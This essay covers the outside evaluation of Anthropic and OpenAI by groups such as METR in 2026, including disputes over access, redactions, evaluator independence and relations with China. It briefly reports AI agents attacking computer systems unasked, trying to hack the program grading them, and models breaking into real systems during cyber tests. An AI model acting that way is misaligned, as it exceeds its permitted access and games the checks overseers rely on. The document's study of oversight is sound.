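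Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is less sure that these reports should be taken at face value. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so other companies may misjudge what recruits care about. He also objects that a company that stays at the front to set an example speeds up the race it wants to slow down.

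But both companies were under pressure before September. In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Anthropic had disclosed less severe incidents. An Anthropic researcher had resigned and publicly warned about the dangers of AI, and more than a thousand employees across the industry had signed the July statement on pacing. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would wait.

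Outside evaluators were already at work, too. METR produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* under pilot agreements with several companies, none of which had the right to approve the industry-wide report. On 31 August, Anthropic announced plans for METR to review its incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR's access for its study of research speed began on 12 August, a month before the pledge.

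Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence by mid-October. Its signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its four agreements as a way of meeting that commitment. Mowshowitz finds this explanation plausible but notes that OpenAI doesn't mention Altman's pledge, which he reads as a retreat. The Accord's wording is much easier to satisfy than a promise of employee-like access, and OpenAI's programme appears to satisfy it.

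Anthropic's move probably influenced what Altman promised more than what OpenAI delivered. OpenAI might well have invited assessors anyway because of its incident and the Accord. Without Anthropic's example, though, critics would have had no stronger programme to compare OpenAI's with. It's hard to say more, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done that autumn without Amodei's essay.

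### What the evaluators found

An evaluator can agree with the conclusion of a company's risk report and still leave readers less confident than the report did. In August, Anthropic reported that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

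METR wrote this review before the new terms applied. It had no employee-like access and relied on the internal version of the risk report, which contains examples that the public version leaves out. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

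The reasoning is more useful to a rival than the verdict. Safety that depends on models being weak ends as the models improve, so a reassuring judgement about July is little evidence about the following summer. Someone who read only the public report might have expected that safety to last longer.

A second METR team, which had much greater access, published its results on 5 November in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

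The companion study of research speed found a smaller discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

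METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team held this view but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. In the main analysis of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself. It acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted so much of the evidence that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

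Preparing evidence for an outsider can expose mistakes before the outsider reads it. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models broke into real computer systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. Its first disclosure had been sincere but incomplete, so it is hard to judge a developer's honesty by whether its records are complete.

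### The charge of publicity

The harshest criticism came within days of Amodei's essay. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside, and that presenting METR as a meaningful check is so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

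Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, but this rule doesn't cover friendships. METR's reviews are a better answer to Gyges, because an organisation doing publicity for Anthropic would probably not have called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate. But the reviews don't answer the point about authority, since Anthropic can ignore a damning conclusion that METR publishes or decline to renew the arrangement.

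OpenAI's critics focus on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would discourage whistleblowers, on whom earlier proposals for detecting hidden training runs relied heavily.

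OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI invited credible organisations without being forced to, but says just as firmly that the result falls short of Altman's promise.

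*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Better access wouldn't solve this, and Cotra would like companies to publish the evidence itself so that the field can develop standards, instead of asking everyone to trust an evaluator's private judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

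McCandlish's defence is reasonable. If the redacted material would help competitors, Anthropic is right to withhold it, but they then can't examine Anthropic's conclusion, which limits what this kind of disclosure can do between rivals.

### Competitors at home and abroad

American competitors have some ways around that difficulty. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each has direct experience of the organisation judging the other. Both face the same courts and regulators, and a false statement by one could bring legal trouble that the other would hear about. They compete for the same engineers, some of whom move between them and know how each behaves. The mechanism Amodei describes, in which recruits and customers reward good practice, also works mostly within this shared market.

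These disclosures carry little weight with the Chinese government. A Chinese official reading METR's reports would see that an American company had invited in an American nonprofit, and that the reports leave out the most informative evidence. Chinese experts can't question METR's staff about that evidence or choose a different training run to examine. To check a run themselves, they would need something closer to signed reports from the chips or workload logs they could query, and the evaluator programmes aren't designed to supply these to a foreign government.

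The message accompanying the evidence is not very reassuring either. Amodei wrote in his November essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants the United States to maintain export controls. He also supports three bills restricting chips, including the Chip Security Act. These positions are consistent for someone who fears both reckless development and Chinese dominance. But the Chinese government reads the offer of openness together with the restrictions on its chip supply, which it has already denounced.

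The findings could alarm a foreign rival. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before has led some Americans to call for new regulation. People in China could just as easily cite it to argue for spending more to catch up.

Amodei does not expect evaluators to settle matters between governments. He thinks governments could most easily agree to ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit for recursive self-improvement harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent.

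The more direct contacts with China have come from governments and researchers. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The paper on verification by Shih, Song and their Chinese and Western co-authors followed in November. Neither is good evidence that Beijing was responding to Anthropic's decision to go first, because the hotline came from talks between the two governments and the researchers can't commit either government.
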